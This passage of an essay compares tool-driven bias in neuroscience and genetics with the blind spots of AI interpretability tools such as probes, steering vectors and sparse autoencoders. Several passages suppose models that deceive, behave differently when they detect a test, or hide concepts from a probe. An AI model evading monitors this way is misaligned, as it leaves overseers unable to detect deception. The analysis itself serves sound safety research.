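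The last two cases are less convincing. John Eccles believed for years that neurons in the brain and spinal cord signal electrically. Parker credits his change of mind to the philosopher Karl Popper, who urged him to state the idea precisely enough to be refuted. But Popper's advice would have been little use without the very fine glass electrode that provided the refutation. Inside a cat's motor neuron, the electrode recorded inhibition alone, where Eccles had predicted excitation first.

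Joseph Altman found evidence in the 1960s that new neurons form in adults, and Michael Kaplan found more in the 1970s. Other scientists disbelieved them, and both eventually left the subject. Scientists accepted the finding in the 1990s, after several groups reproduced it with a chemical label that was quicker and simpler to use. Parker argues that the lack of a tool had not held the field back, because the evidence already existed. That is fair, but Parker also says that the newer methods weakened the authority of senior sceptics. A tool that lets more people check a result seems to deserve more than minor credit for its acceptance.

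Bickle and Parker each chose cases that suit their argument. Bickle started from techniques and Parker from changes of concept, so neither list can show how often tools lead. The lists also barely overlap in time, since only one of Parker's five cases, the new neurons, falls clearly within the sixty years Bickle covers.

Kuhn's standard is too demanding for the streetlight worry anyway, because a field can keep all its concepts and still work mostly on whatever its tools make easy. Boyden's remark about tractability, which Parker uses as evidence against a revolution, fairly describes how that could happen.

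### Why the new tools went to memory

New tools catch on in some subjects and not others. In *Why have “revolutionary” tools found purchase in memory science?*, Colaço and Robins (2023) point out that Karl Deisseroth, the psychiatrist whose laboratory developed optogenetics, wanted to find the causes of mental illness. Research on disease also produced chemical treatments that make a whole brain transparent, so that researchers can trace neurons through it under a microscope without slicing it. Yet memory researchers enthusiastically adopted both tools.

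Colaço and Robins explain this by what memory researchers already believed. These researchers think the brain encodes, stores and later retrieves memories, so they badly wanted a way to switch on the stored trace directly. Most also think the trace lies in connections among neurons, perhaps across several regions, which makes it worth the effort to turn an intact brain transparent. Researchers who think remembering is closer to imagining have not used optogenetics to look for stored traces. One group that suspects memories are stored in molecules inside cells has proposed a quite different tool, a search of the genome for variants linked to performance on memory tests.

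So theory helps determine which tools people adopt. Part of the argument relies on guesses about what the field would have done under other beliefs, and Colaço and Robins grant that these could be wrong. Memory researchers may also have adopted optogenetics quickly partly because they already had a way to find the right cells. The Transmitter's *A technical breakthrough for memory studies* describes the TetTag mouse, which allowed Mark Mayford and colleagues to label the neurons active in a chosen period. In 2007 they found that some neurons active during learning were active again during recall. The false-memory experiment used a similar labelling system to pick the neurons that would respond to light.

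### The complaint about behaviour

In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017), Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues argued that neuroscience had let technology push the study of behaviour aside. In their view, neuroscientists had answered easier questions about neurons in place of hard ones, such as what would count as explaining a behaviour, often without noticing. Krakauer and colleagues explicitly reject Bickle's view that molecular biology should be the model for understanding the brain.

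Their argument relies on the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the procedure it follows and the parts that carry out the procedure. Someone who knows the parts, or even how to interfere with them, may still not understand the procedure. Different circuits can produce the same behaviour, and one circuit can contribute to several behaviours.

Their example of what goes wrong is mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it watches another individual perform it. Some researchers concluded that the watching monkey understands the other's intention. But the experiments included no separate behavioural test of whether the monkey understood anything, so these researchers were treating an interpretation as a result.

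The Atlantic collected reactions. Rafael Yuste, who develops recording tools, thought the critics had it backwards because the tools are still too weak. He compared studying single neurons to watching television one pixel at a time. Krakauer replied that moving from neurons to circuits would repeat the mistake on a larger scale. Anne Churchland, who studies decisions, agreed that behaviour is often an afterthought. Ghazanfar complained that journals turned down behavioural studies for "not having enough neuro".

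That complaint is weaker evidence than it sounds. Marina Picciotto, editor in chief of the *Journal of Neuroscience*, said that purely descriptive studies of behaviour probably belong in journals of psychology or similar fields. If those studies moved there, fewer would appear in neuroscience journals even if researchers were doing as many as before.

### Counting papers on genes

The effect should be easier to measure in genetics, because human genes form a finite list and databases record which papers discuss which gene. *Functionally Enigmatic Genes*, a study centred on the brain, reports that more than a third of protein-coding genes had almost no literature after two decades of intensive work.

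Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, tested whether a gene's physical, chemical and biological properties predict how much people study it. They gathered 430 properties for each of 12,948 genes, trained a model on 90% of the genes and predicted the number of papers on each of the rest, repeating this at least 400 times with different splits. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual numbers of papers was 0.64, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no relationship. A model using just 15 of these properties did nearly as well, at 0.61. The 15 included how much of the gene's RNA various tissues contain, how long the gene is and how readily its protein mixes with water. Researchers had suspected that each of the 15 made genes easier or harder to study with traditional methods.

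However, Stoeger and colleagues had no direct measure of how easy a gene is to study. Some of the 15 properties concern how badly people or cells tolerate mutations in the gene, and a gene that the body can't do without is both easier to get a result from and more likely to matter. The analysis also excluded a third of named genes because their data were incomplete, and these tended to have fewer papers.

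The funding figures help distinguish how easy a gene is to study from how important it is. Known links between genes and diseases predicted US National Institutes of Health spending with a correlation of 0.43. A model that used the genes' properties and the dates when scientists first reported related genes in other species reached 0.70, and adding the disease links raised that to only 0.73.

Habit also plays a large part. The 16% of genes that scientists had reported by 1991 accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015. About 27% of genes had never been the subject of a full publication, although Stoeger and colleagues found existing data that could guide experiments on 83% of those. Old technical limits may have determined which genes scientists studied first, but they don't explain why scientists kept studying the same ones. Difficulty doesn't always deter biologists, either. Genes whose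 RNA is undetectable in most adult tissues are usually neglected, but biologists heavily study one of them, TERT, which is involved in controlling how often cells divide.

Modern methods survey nearly all genes at once, so one might expect them to break the habit. Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues (2024), in *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, compared the genes that such experiments picked out ("hits") with those that the resulting papers named in a title or abstract:

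| What the experiment surveyed | Papers | Genes picked out | Genes named in a title or abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of disabling each gene | 15 | 9,268 | 18 |
| Changes in gene activity | 148 | 18,295 | 161 |
| Proteins that bind together | 296 | 7,919 | 311 |
| Gene variants linked to traits | 450 | 1,043 | 413 |

An abstract has no room for 18,000 genes, so the shrinkage itself means little. What matters is which genes survived it. In the first two kinds of experiment, the hits were about as well studied as genes in general, while the genes that reached a title or abstract were much better studied. Later papers citing these experiments mostly kept to the same favourites. (Studies of gene variants are a partial exception, since their hits were already well-studied genes.)

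Fear of being overlooked is a poor reason to avoid less popular genes. Across biomedicine, papers on such genes have tended to collect more citations since 2001, and for these large surveys the choice of genes made no clear difference to citations. Richardson and colleagues can't tell at what point between experiment and write-up the neglected genes are dropped. The same pattern appeared in research on a new disease. *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* reports that researchers passed over genes identified in genome-wide data unless those genes had already been popular before the pandemic.

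### Brains and networks as things to measure

Studying an artificial network is more like conducting these genome-wide surveys than like recording from a brain with an electrode. Anyone who has a model's weights (the values set by training) can record every activation, including in units that rarely respond. They can also rerun the same input and change one number while leaving everything before it untouched. Silva's mice, by contrast, had lacked the enzyme since before birth, and a drug injected into a brain may spread to neighboring tissue.

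This is the complete picture that Yuste wanted. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested the value of such access on the MOS 6502, an old microchip that ran games like *Donkey Kong*. They already knew how the chip worked, but the standard methods of neuroscience did not recover that explanation. Jonas told The Atlantic that what they extracted was "so incredibly superficial". Krakauer and colleagues also cite a roundworm whose every neuron and connection is known, but the chip is the closer parallel because a wiring diagram contains less information than a full recording. The test involved only one chip, and the methods were made for brains, but the failure still shows that complete access does not produce understanding by itself.

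The difficulty moves to analysis. If a model has 60 layers and each activation has 8,000 entries, one token produces 480,000 numbers. Nobody can read them all, so researchers use a probe or a sparse autoencoder to reduce them to something a person can understand. Researchers then can't see what the reduction drops, just as neuroscientists can't see a cell their electrode missed, but another researcher can recover the lost information by running the model again and looking for something else.

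Some sampling bias remains too. At two bytes per number, those activations take up about a megabyte per token, or roughly a terabyte for a million tokens, so researchers often save only a few layers. They also choose the inputs, so a model that misbehaves only after one unusual request will look harmless if they never try that request.

Exact control does not make experiments easy to interpret. Bickle mentions evidence that abruptly switching off one brain circuit can disturb others downstream, so a change in behaviour may not reveal what the first circuit was for. Ablating part of a model carries the same risk, because later layers may receive activations unlike any they met in training. Interpretability researchers could also repeat the mirror-neuron mistake. If a probe responds both when a model lies and when it reads a story about a liar, it has detected something the two situations share,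 and researchers need a separate test to tell whether the model is deceiving anyone. The charge that tools have crowded out the study of behaviour carries over less well, because a researcher can try thousands of prompts on a language model without having to train any animals.

Access to the systems being studied is more uneven in AI interpretability than in most of neuroscience. Companies usually keep the weights of their strongest models private, and paying customers receive text but not activations. Staff at Anthropic can steer Claude Sonnet 4.5 by intervening on its internals. Most outsiders work on models whose weights anyone can download, and often on small ones, because large models need a lot of expensive hardware. They therefore use small open models much as biologists use mice. Stoeger and colleagues found that human genes with no counterpart in other species get significantly less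 study. If some kinds of processing appear only in the largest models, outside researchers could similarly neglect them because the models they can study lack them.

### An MRI scanner for AI

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and others have compared interpretability to an MRI scanner for AI, but researchers with a model's weights can measure its activity more precisely than MRI can measure a brain's. Even functional MRI gives only a blurred and delayed estimate of what neurons are doing, while these researchers can compute the exact values of the model's internal activations. They can also switch off part of the model to see what changes, which a scanner can't do to a brain.

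Comparing interpretability to a brain scan overstates how well it can diagnose models. Radiologists can recognise a tumour on a scan because doctors have spent decades comparing scans with what surgeons and pathologists found, and because healthy brains are laid out in much the same way. Interpretability researchers have few confirmed cases of deceptive models to compare with honest ones, and a direction found in one model usually doesn't carry over directly to another.

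Functional MRI is the better match for current interpretability. Researchers made progress on interpreting a falling fMRI signal only by measuring oxygen and glucose use separately. The equivalent for a deception probe would be independent proof that the model was deceiving someone at the time.

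## What each interpretability tool can find by construction

The formulas for a probe, a steering vector and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) determine what kinds of structure each can detect, so interpretability researchers can use the formulas alone to work out some of what these tools miss. The simplest failure can be shown with an activation that contains only two numbers.

### Four points and no dividing line

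Suppose a model is answering yes-or-no questions about whether claims are true, and the first number in its activation is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The second number is 1 if the model is about to answer yes and 0 if it is about to answer no.

| Activation | The claim is | The model answers | Is the answer false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | false | no | no |
| (0, 1) | false | yes | yes |
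| (1, 0) | true | no | yes |
| (1, 1) | true | yes | no |

An answer is false when exactly one of the two numbers is 1, which makes falsehood the *exclusive or* (XOR) of the two. To build a steering vector for false answers, a researcher takes the average of the false cases, (0, 1) and (1, 0), and subtracts the average of the true cases, (0, 0) and (1, 1). Both averages are (0.5, 0.5), so the difference is (0, 0), and adding it to an activation does nothing at any strength, even if the researcher collects more examples.

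A linear classifier computes $w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + b$ and flags the answer as false if the result is above zero. To get all four points right it would need

$$b \le 0, \qquad w_1 + w_2 + b \le 0, \qquad w_1 + b > 0, \qquad w_2 + b > 0$$

Adding the first two conditions gives $w_1 + w_2 + 2b \le 0$, and adding the last two gives $w_1 + w_2 + 2b > 0$, so no choice of weights and $b$ satisfies all four conditions. Weights of 1 and 1 with $b = -0.5$ satisfy three of them, flagging both false answers but also flagging (1, 1).

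Training a probe doesn't produce even that classifier. Under the usual loss for probes, the classifier has an average loss of 0.78, while one that ignores the activation and always gives a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, so training settles on the constant guess. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on erasing concepts from activations, proves a general version of this result. In any number of dimensions, and for every convex loss, including the usual one, a linear predictor can't beat the best constant guess if and only if every class has the same mean. The proof shows that a linear predictor's average loss is never lower than it would be if each activation were replaced by the mean of its class. If the means are all the same, the predictor would then give the same output every time, so it can't do better than the best constant guess.

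The theorem doesn't make every direction useless. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still rank examples better than chance when the means are equal. Suppose three lies in four score −1 along some direction and the fourth scores 3, while every honest answer scores 0. Both averages are 0, but an honest answer outranks a lie three times in four. (In the four-point example even ranking fails, because the points are symmetrical.)

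Exactly equal means are also a special case. If true claims answered with yes were much more common than false claims answered with no, the mean for correct answers would shift toward (1, 1). A probe would then do a little better than guessing, but by learning how common each combination is instead of whether an answer is correct.

The model's next layer can easily compute XOR. Many networks use units that compute a weighted sum and then apply ReLU, which replaces negative results with zero. Two such units are enough, and more than one pair works. Route A uses $\text{ReLU}(h_1 - h_2)$ and $\text{ReLU}(h_2 - h_1)$. Route B uses $\text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2)$ and $\text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - 1)$.

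| Activation | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (2, 1) |

Adding the two numbers in route A gives XOR, and so does subtracting twice the second number from the first in route B. A linear probe on either would now be perfect. But route A gives the same two numbers for (0, 0) and (1, 1), and route B gives the same two for (0, 1) and (1, 0), so neither route's numbers can be calculated from the other's. Two models can therefore compute the same thing with activations that don't match, which Lampinen and colleagues give as one reason complicated features are hard to find by comparing networks.

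### What the last layer guarantees

The standard reply is that nothing which affects the output can stay hidden in this way until the end. A language model's final step is linear. It scores each possible token $t$ as $w_t \cdot h$, so it prefers "yes" to "no" when

$$(w_{\text{yes}} - w_{\text{no}}) \cdot h > 0$$

A language model's last layer is a linear classifier. If a model apologised after every false answer and never otherwise, that layer would have to separate false answers from correct ones along a direction by the time the apology began.

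*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) extends this argument to earlier layers. Attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions in the text, also passes what it copies through a linear map. The paper proves that any feature the model reads through such a map must lie in a fixed subspace (a set of directions that does not change with the context). The theorem is close to a restatement of its premise, since it covers only features that a linear map can read.

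Their experiment is more informative. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to do division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around as on a clock, but replaced its linear final step with a small nonlinear network. The model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%. In some training runs the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and the probe succeeded in exactly those runs. A linear final step therefore seems to force an arrangement that a linear probe can read, which training does not reliably produce otherwise.

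The guarantee is weaker for earlier layers. The last layer has to contain what the model will write next, but not necessarily why. For example, a model's middle layers could combine two cues, classify the prompt as a test and switch the output to a polite answer. Only the polite answer would have to be linearly readable in the last layer, and a probe for it would reveal little more than reading the answer would.

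Intermediate layers can use information that a linear probe on the previous layer would miss, even though each of their units starts by reading a direction through a weighted sum. In Route B, both units read the same direction, $h_1 + h_2$. The false answers sit at 1 along that direction, between correct answers at 0 and 2, so no single threshold separates them. XOR becomes linearly readable only in the two units' combined output. Attention also determines which positions to copy from by multiplying activations together, and Saurez and colleagues acknowledge that features working through this selection may not obey their theorem.

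### What reconstruction rewards

An SAE can represent XOR because its encoder is nonlinear. Route A's two units would work as dictionary entries, each activating on half of the false answers. Whether training produces such entries depends on how they affect the loss.

Take a feature that appears in a fraction $p$ of activations, always with strength $s$, and suppose that it doesn't overlap with other features. Without a dictionary entry, the SAE pays a squared error of $s^2$ each time the feature appears. With one, the cheapest strength is $s - \lambda/2$, slightly too low because of the sparsity penalty $\lambda$, and the average saving is

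$$p\left(s - \frac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, three features would compare as follows:

| Feature | Strength | How often it appears | Average saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and common | 3 | 1 in 100 | 0.087 |
| Weak and common | 0.3 | 1 in 100 | 0.0006 |
| Strong and rare | 3 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00009 |

An SAE with limited room will learn strong features long before weak ones, because its loss squares the error and so favours whatever accounts for most of the variance. The loss doesn't depend on what the model does with a feature. A later layer can multiply a weak signal by ten and act on it, so a feature of strength 0.3 may matter as much to the model's behaviour as one of strength 3. Variance explained, the usual score for SAEs, has the same bias. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a single very large direction can dominate it.

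Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat SAE training as a problem of sharing out dictionary entries. If feature $i$ appears with frequency $p_i$ and leaves a loss of $L_i(n_i)$ when it has $n_i$ entries, the best SAE minimises

$$\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i)$$

for a fixed total number of entries. If every feature is a single direction that is either present at full strength or absent, one entry each is enough, and an SAE with a thousand entries learns the thousand most common features.

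Features with several dimensions complicate this. If a feature's values lie on a circle, which takes two dimensions, an SAE can keep lowering its loss by adding entries that each cover a shorter arc. If the loss keeps falling slowly, a common circular feature can use up entries that would otherwise have gone to rarer features. In one simulation with a single feature of this sort, an SAE with 100 million entries found only 3 million features. Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real SAEs waste this many entries. When they let the distance from the centre vary as well as the angle, the loss stopped falling after a few entries, so real features that vary in strength may not cause this problem.

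Natural language autoencoders have a related bias. The copy of the model that writes the text has many nonlinear layers, so it could in principle report an XOR, but its reward depends only on how well the text helps rebuild the activation. In the four-point example, "the claim is true and the model will answer no" already determines both numbers. Adding that the answer is therefore false does not improve the reconstruction, even though an auditor would most want to know that.

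### The shapes that different designs assume

An SAE's encoder also uses a rule to decide which dictionary entries to switch on, and the rule limits the shape of the region where an entry can be on. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) works out these regions for three common designs. A ReLU SAE switches an entry on when a weighted sum of the activation is above zero. A JumpReLU SAE does the same with a higher threshold. A TopK SAE keeps only the $K$ largest strengths, so an entry is on only if its strength is greater than most of the others.

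| Design | Where an entry is on | What it assumes about concepts |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU and JumpReLU | One side of a flat boundary | A flat boundary can separate each concept from the rest |
| TopK | Wedges that widen away from the origin | Concepts lie at different angles and have the same number of dimensions |

A concept can be a direction and still fail the first assumption. Suppose calm, irritated and furious texts have strengths of 0, 2 and 5 along an anger direction. A ReLU entry can pick out the furious texts, or the irritated and furious texts together, but not the irritated texts alone. TopK has trouble too, because the irritated and furious texts lie at the same angle and the calm texts lie at the origin.

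Hindupur and colleagues tested the assumptions on clusters of artificial points, with each cluster standing for a concept. They scored dictionary entries from 0 to 1, where 1 means that an entry was on for every point in the cluster and no others. The ReLU and JumpReLU designs scored 1 on a cluster that a straight line could separate from the rest, but never above 0.5 on one that no line could separate. In another test, the clusters had between 6 and 126 dimensions. A TopK SAE's error on a cluster fell below a fifth of the cluster's variance only when $K$ was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions, so a setting that suited the simplest concept failed on all the others. ReLU and JumpReLU did much better because they can use more entries for some inputs than for others.

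*What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (2025), a shorter account of the work by the same group, says that an entry "will never activate" for a concept outside the shapes its design allows. This is stronger than the experiment supports, because the ReLU entries did activate for the awkward cluster, though they also activated for its neighbours. A researcher browsing the dictionary would find an entry that seemed to mean several things and would probably move on to a clearer one.

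Hindupur and colleagues also designed SpaDE, an SAE that stores sample points and switches entries on according to how close an activation is to each point. It scored 1 on both clusters. But SpaDE assumes that distance separates concepts, and making it too sparse may split a concept into special cases. According to *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), methods that treat concepts as points rebuild an activation as a mixture of stored points, which can't lie outside the region those points enclose, whereas a direction can extend as far as necessary. Changing designs therefore replaces one set of blind spots with another. Running two designs on the same activations would at least show where their results differ.

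### Features of the activations and features of the model

Even an SAE that suited the geometry of the activations and reconstructed them perfectly might describe the model badly, because a standard SAE learns from the activations at one layer, which don't show how later layers use them.

Suppose a model processes pictures of red and blue squares and circles, and its later layers use colour and shape separately. An SAE with four dictionary entries could assign them to red, blue, square and circle, with two active at a time, or to red square, red circle, blue square and blue circle, with one active at a time. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly. If each colour and shape has a strength of 1 and their directions are at right angles, the sparsity penalty applies to a total strength of 2 in the first dictionary and about 1.41 in the second (the length of the colour and shape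 vectors added together). Training therefore favours the second dictionary, which has "red square" as a basic feature, although no later part of the model uses it as one. The activations would be the same if the later layers responded to each coloured shape as a unit, so no method that uses activations alone could distinguish the two models.

An SAE can also learn patterns in the data that the model never uses. If two quantities always vary together in the training text, they will vary together in the activations, and the SAE may devote entries to that relationship.

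Defenders of SAEs reply that combined features no longer need fewer active entries once many features are active together. With three active colours and three active shapes, a combined dictionary needs nine active entries and a separate one needs six. Researchers can also steer with an entry, or ablate it, and see whether the output changes as expected. Critics accept that this shows an entry has some effect. But they object that subtracting "red square" would change the output whether the model represents colour and shape together or separately, and that such a test relies on evidence beyond the activations.

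Other defenders don't much mind whether the units are the model's own, and would be glad to learn that a model represents redness and squareness at all. Critics reply that the raw activation already contains every feature in some combination, so by that standard nobody needs an SAE. This reply seems to overlook that people can read "red square" but can't read four thousand numbers. The choice of units does matter for prediction, though. If an auditor finds an SAE entry for lying in job interviews, it could reflect one narrow habit or a general lying feature that happened to occur alongside an interview feature, and only the general feature would be a reason to expect lies elsewhere.

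In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) tried to fix the problem by changing the loss. They put the SAE's reconstruction back into the model, ran the rest of the computation and trained the SAE to keep the model's predictions the same. They then compared an ordinary SAE with a new one that worsened the predictions of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, by a similar amount. The ordinary SAE averaged 69 active entries at a time and the new one averaged 28, so much of what the ordinary SAE described had little effect on the output.

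However, with the new SAE, activations in later layers were further from the originals, which suggests that the model was reaching similar predictions through different computations. Braun and colleagues added a penalty for this, which largely solved the problem but required about nine more active entries. Training took between 2 and 3.5 times as long as usual. Their measure of importance is still an average over ordinary text, so a feature that decides one answer in a million would have almost no effect on it.

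### Computing on encrypted activations

In all these examples, someone who knew what to look for could have found it. Lampinen and colleagues use *homomorphic encryption*, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting them, as a limiting case where that is no longer true.

A crude version hides each number by adding a secret one. To have a stranger add 5 and 3, you could give them $5 + 37 = 42$ and $3 + 81 = 84$. The stranger returns 126 without learning either original number, and you subtract 37 and 81 to get 8. Full versions also handle multiplication, so they can carry out any calculation built from addition and multiplication.

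None of the tools discussed so far would work on a network that computed with encrypted activations. *A review of homomorphic encryption and software tools* (2015) explains that encrypting the same message repeatedly gives different and seemingly unrelated results. The activations for one concept would then share no pattern that a probe could learn, even a nonlinear one, unless it could break the encryption. So even if a network computes something reliably, its activations may not contain a readable version of it.

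Language models are very unlikely to encrypt their concepts this way. Homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that limits of this kind push learning systems toward simpler formats. Ordinary training rewards a model for predicting text, and encryption would use up layers without improving the predictions. Because the output has to be readable, the model's weights would also have to include the means of decryption, and a researcher with the weights could look for it there. Training a model to score well on a probe could reward it for hiding a concept, but moving the concept somewhere the probe didn't reach would be much easier than encrypting it.

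### The case for staying linear

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) show why researchers can't easily make up for all that linear tools miss by switching to more flexible ones. They examined *causal abstraction*, a way of testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm.

One task uses sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. A simple algorithm would first record whether the giver was mentioned first or second, then name the other person. To check whether a model works like this, a researcher takes its activations for two sentences and passes them through a map that is supposed to gather the information about order in one place. The researcher swaps that part between the sentences, reverses the map and lets the model finish. The swap succeeds if the answer changes as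 it would under the algorithm.

Sutter and colleagues tried this on a language model with 410 million weights at different stages of training. With linear maps, the success rate roughly followed the model's ability at the task and came close to 100% only at the end of training. With a sufficiently complex nonlinear map, it was close to 100% throughout, even before training, when the weights were random and the model couldn't do the task.

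They also proved that, with no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task, under a few conditions. The main ones are that different inputs always produce different activations and that, for any given output, each layer has some activation that would produce it. Because each input's activations are unique, a flexible enough map can identify the input from them, compute what the algorithm would do next and supply an activation that makes the network give that answer. The match then explains nothing about the network, because the map itself carries out the algorithm.

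In the four-point example, a nonlinear probe could compute XOR from the two numbers itself and flag every false answer, even if the model never compared its answer with the truth. Restricting the probe to linear functions prevents this. If a linear probe succeeds at some later layer, an earlier layer must have combined the two numbers, whether or not the model goes on to use the result. The linear probe's failure at the first layer is therefore the right result if the researcher wants to know whether the model has already worked out that its answer is false. It is misleading only if the researcher wants to know whether the model could work this out in its next step.

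Even linear maps may have been doing part of the task, since Sutter and colleagues found that their success rate was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy. In a small network that compared pairs of inputs, linear maps gave much worse results at the third layer than at earlier ones, as if the network had partly discarded the information. Nonlinear maps did nearly perfectly at every layer, which could mean that the information had changed form or that the maps were supplying it.

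Researchers can also restrict a flexible map by requiring it to work on new kinds of input. The theorem shows that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples. When Sutter and colleagues trained the nonlinear map on one set of names and tested it on another, it did badly. The requirement excludes some empty explanations without assuming that concepts are directions. It won't exclude all of them, since in other experiments the maps did well on new examples of the same kind.

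Sutter and colleagues advise using linear maps when there is reason to think that the features are linear, as there is for some concepts. Saurez and colleagues took directions from the names of five countries in a model with eight billion weights and used them to classify descriptions such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". Using the best-performing part of the model, they classified 83% correctly. The same method got only 52% right on six emotions. But researchers already had names for these concepts, and much of the wider evidence that models represent concepts as directions comes from linear tools, which would have found linear features most easily anyway.

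## Tests where the right answer is known

The clearest evidence of detection bias comes from tasks and data that researchers designed themselves. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) reports the experiment on the two-feature network that Lampinen and colleagues discussed in their 2025 warning to neuroscientists.

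### An easy feature and a hard one

The network had four layers and took in a list of 32 ones and zeros. It had to give two answers about each list. The easy answer was the value of one particular entry. The hard answer was whether four other entries added up to an odd number. If those entries are 1, 0, 1 and 1, the total is 3 and the answer is yes. Flipping any one of the four flips the answer, so no single entry helps predict it. This is the XOR problem with four inputs instead of two. The other 27 entries were noise.

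After training, the network got both answers right on every unseen test list. In the layer just before the output, the easy answer accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%, although each answer had one output, computed from one weighted sum of that layer's activations.

Steering confirmed that the network used both features. The researchers could flip every hard answer without changing an easy one by adding or subtracting a difference vector for the hard answer, and the reverse worked too. The hard answer needed a much smaller push. A feature with two equally common values, whose average activations lie a distance $D$ apart, contributes $D^2/4$ to the variance. A tenfold gap in variance therefore means that the average activations for the easy feature's two values lie about three times as far apart as those for the hard feature ($\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$).

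Many analyses simplify activations by keeping only their *principal components*, the directions along which they vary most. With only the top two components, the network still gave the easy answer perfectly, but its hard answers were no better than chance with fewer than four. A plot of the top two shows two tidy clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and a viewer would reasonably conclude that the network computes only that feature. The more easy features a network learned, the further down the list of components the hard one appeared.

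Comparisons between networks went wrong in the same way. A standard method checks whether two networks treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. Networks that had learned the same hard tasks could score as less similar to each other than to a network that had learned only easy ones.

This is direct evidence of detection bias in methods that rank structure by variance, because the researchers varied the kind of structure and held its role fixed. A linear probe for the hard answer would have found it immediately, since the network's last step is a linear classifier that uses it. But somebody would have to think of training that probe. There are 35,960 ways to choose four entries from 32, and a network could apply many rules besides oddness to them.

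Ignoring variance altogether wouldn't help much. The network has two outputs, so at most two dimensions of the last layer's activations can affect its answers. A tool that weighted every dimension equally would mostly report noise.

### Why the easy feature takes up more room

The order of learning explains part of the gap. The network learned the easy answer almost immediately, and even before training, a linear classifier could recover that answer from the same layer with at least 98% accuracy. The easy feature's variance kept growing long after the network had learned it, especially while the network was improving fastest on the hard answer. When the researchers trained a network on the hard task first and added the easy one later, the gap narrowed but the easy feature still dominated.

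The rest arises mostly because a complicated feature can be computed in several ways, as with the two routes to XOR. The network's intermediate work may lie along directions that don't match the final answer. To include this work, the researchers measured the variance explained by all 16 patterns that the four entries can form. The gap stayed large when the network learned both tasks together, but vanished when it learned the hard task first. So the 5% figure partly reflects measuring only the final answer.

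Features present in 10% of the training examples also explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in half of them, even though the network got both right.

Lampinen and colleagues argue that the inferences researchers draw from a network's representations are biased, though they admit that "bias" may be the wrong word for the network itself, which simply represents different computations differently. Experiments that intervene on the network don't fully solve this, because researchers usually use the same variance-driven tools to choose where to intervene. They may confirm that everything they found matters and still miss half of what the network computes.

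### Planted features

Lampinen and colleagues expected sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to share the bias but did not train one. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* describes a direct test in which researchers generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each artificial activation by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. They then trained four SAE designs, each with a dictionary of exactly 3,200 entries and a target of 20 active at a time.

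When every feature was equally common, three of the designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 features. BatchTopK found three. A wrong dictionary can still approximate most activations because so many directions are packed into so few dimensions. The TopK design recovered 99.9% of the features, which shows that the correct dictionary could be learned. The researchers credit TopK's strict limit on active entries, which leaves training less freedom to settle on a different solution.

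That failure did not favor any particular kind of feature. A bias toward common features appeared when the researchers made some features far more common than others, with frequencies ranging from roughly one activation in 16 down to one in 300,000. All four designs now explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the others between 7% and 9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. Nobody could have told from the 71% alone that features were missing, or which ones.

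### The wrong number of active entries

The SAEs in that test at least had the right target for the number of active entries. Nobody knows the right number for a real model, and researchers have usually treated it as a matter of preference. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) shows that a target below the true number corrupts the dictionary.

Suppose two features, at right angles and each of strength 1, appear together 80% of the time and alone 20% of the time, and an SAE can use only one entry at a time. If it has a correct entry for each feature, it must leave one out whenever both appear, so its average squared error is $0.8 \times 1 = 0.8$. A single entry pointing halfway between them reproduces the pair exactly and has an error of 0.5 when only one is present, so its average is $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.1$. Training will therefore produce the blend, although it represents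 neither feature.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built artificial activations from 50 features, with 11 active on average. An SAE with a target of 11 active entries learned all 50 features exactly. With a target of 18 it learned many correct entries, but with a target of 5 every entry was a mixture of features. They also built an SAE by hand from the true features and limited it to 5 active entries. Its squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the SAE trained with a target of 5. Anyone choosing between these two by the usual plot of sparsity against reconstruction would have rejected the one built from the true features.

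Starting from the right answer doesn't help. In a smaller example with two features active on average, an SAE initialized with the true features moved away from them during training when it was given a target of 1.8 active features. The paper also proves that under these conditions the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the error, so some small change to it always reduces the error.

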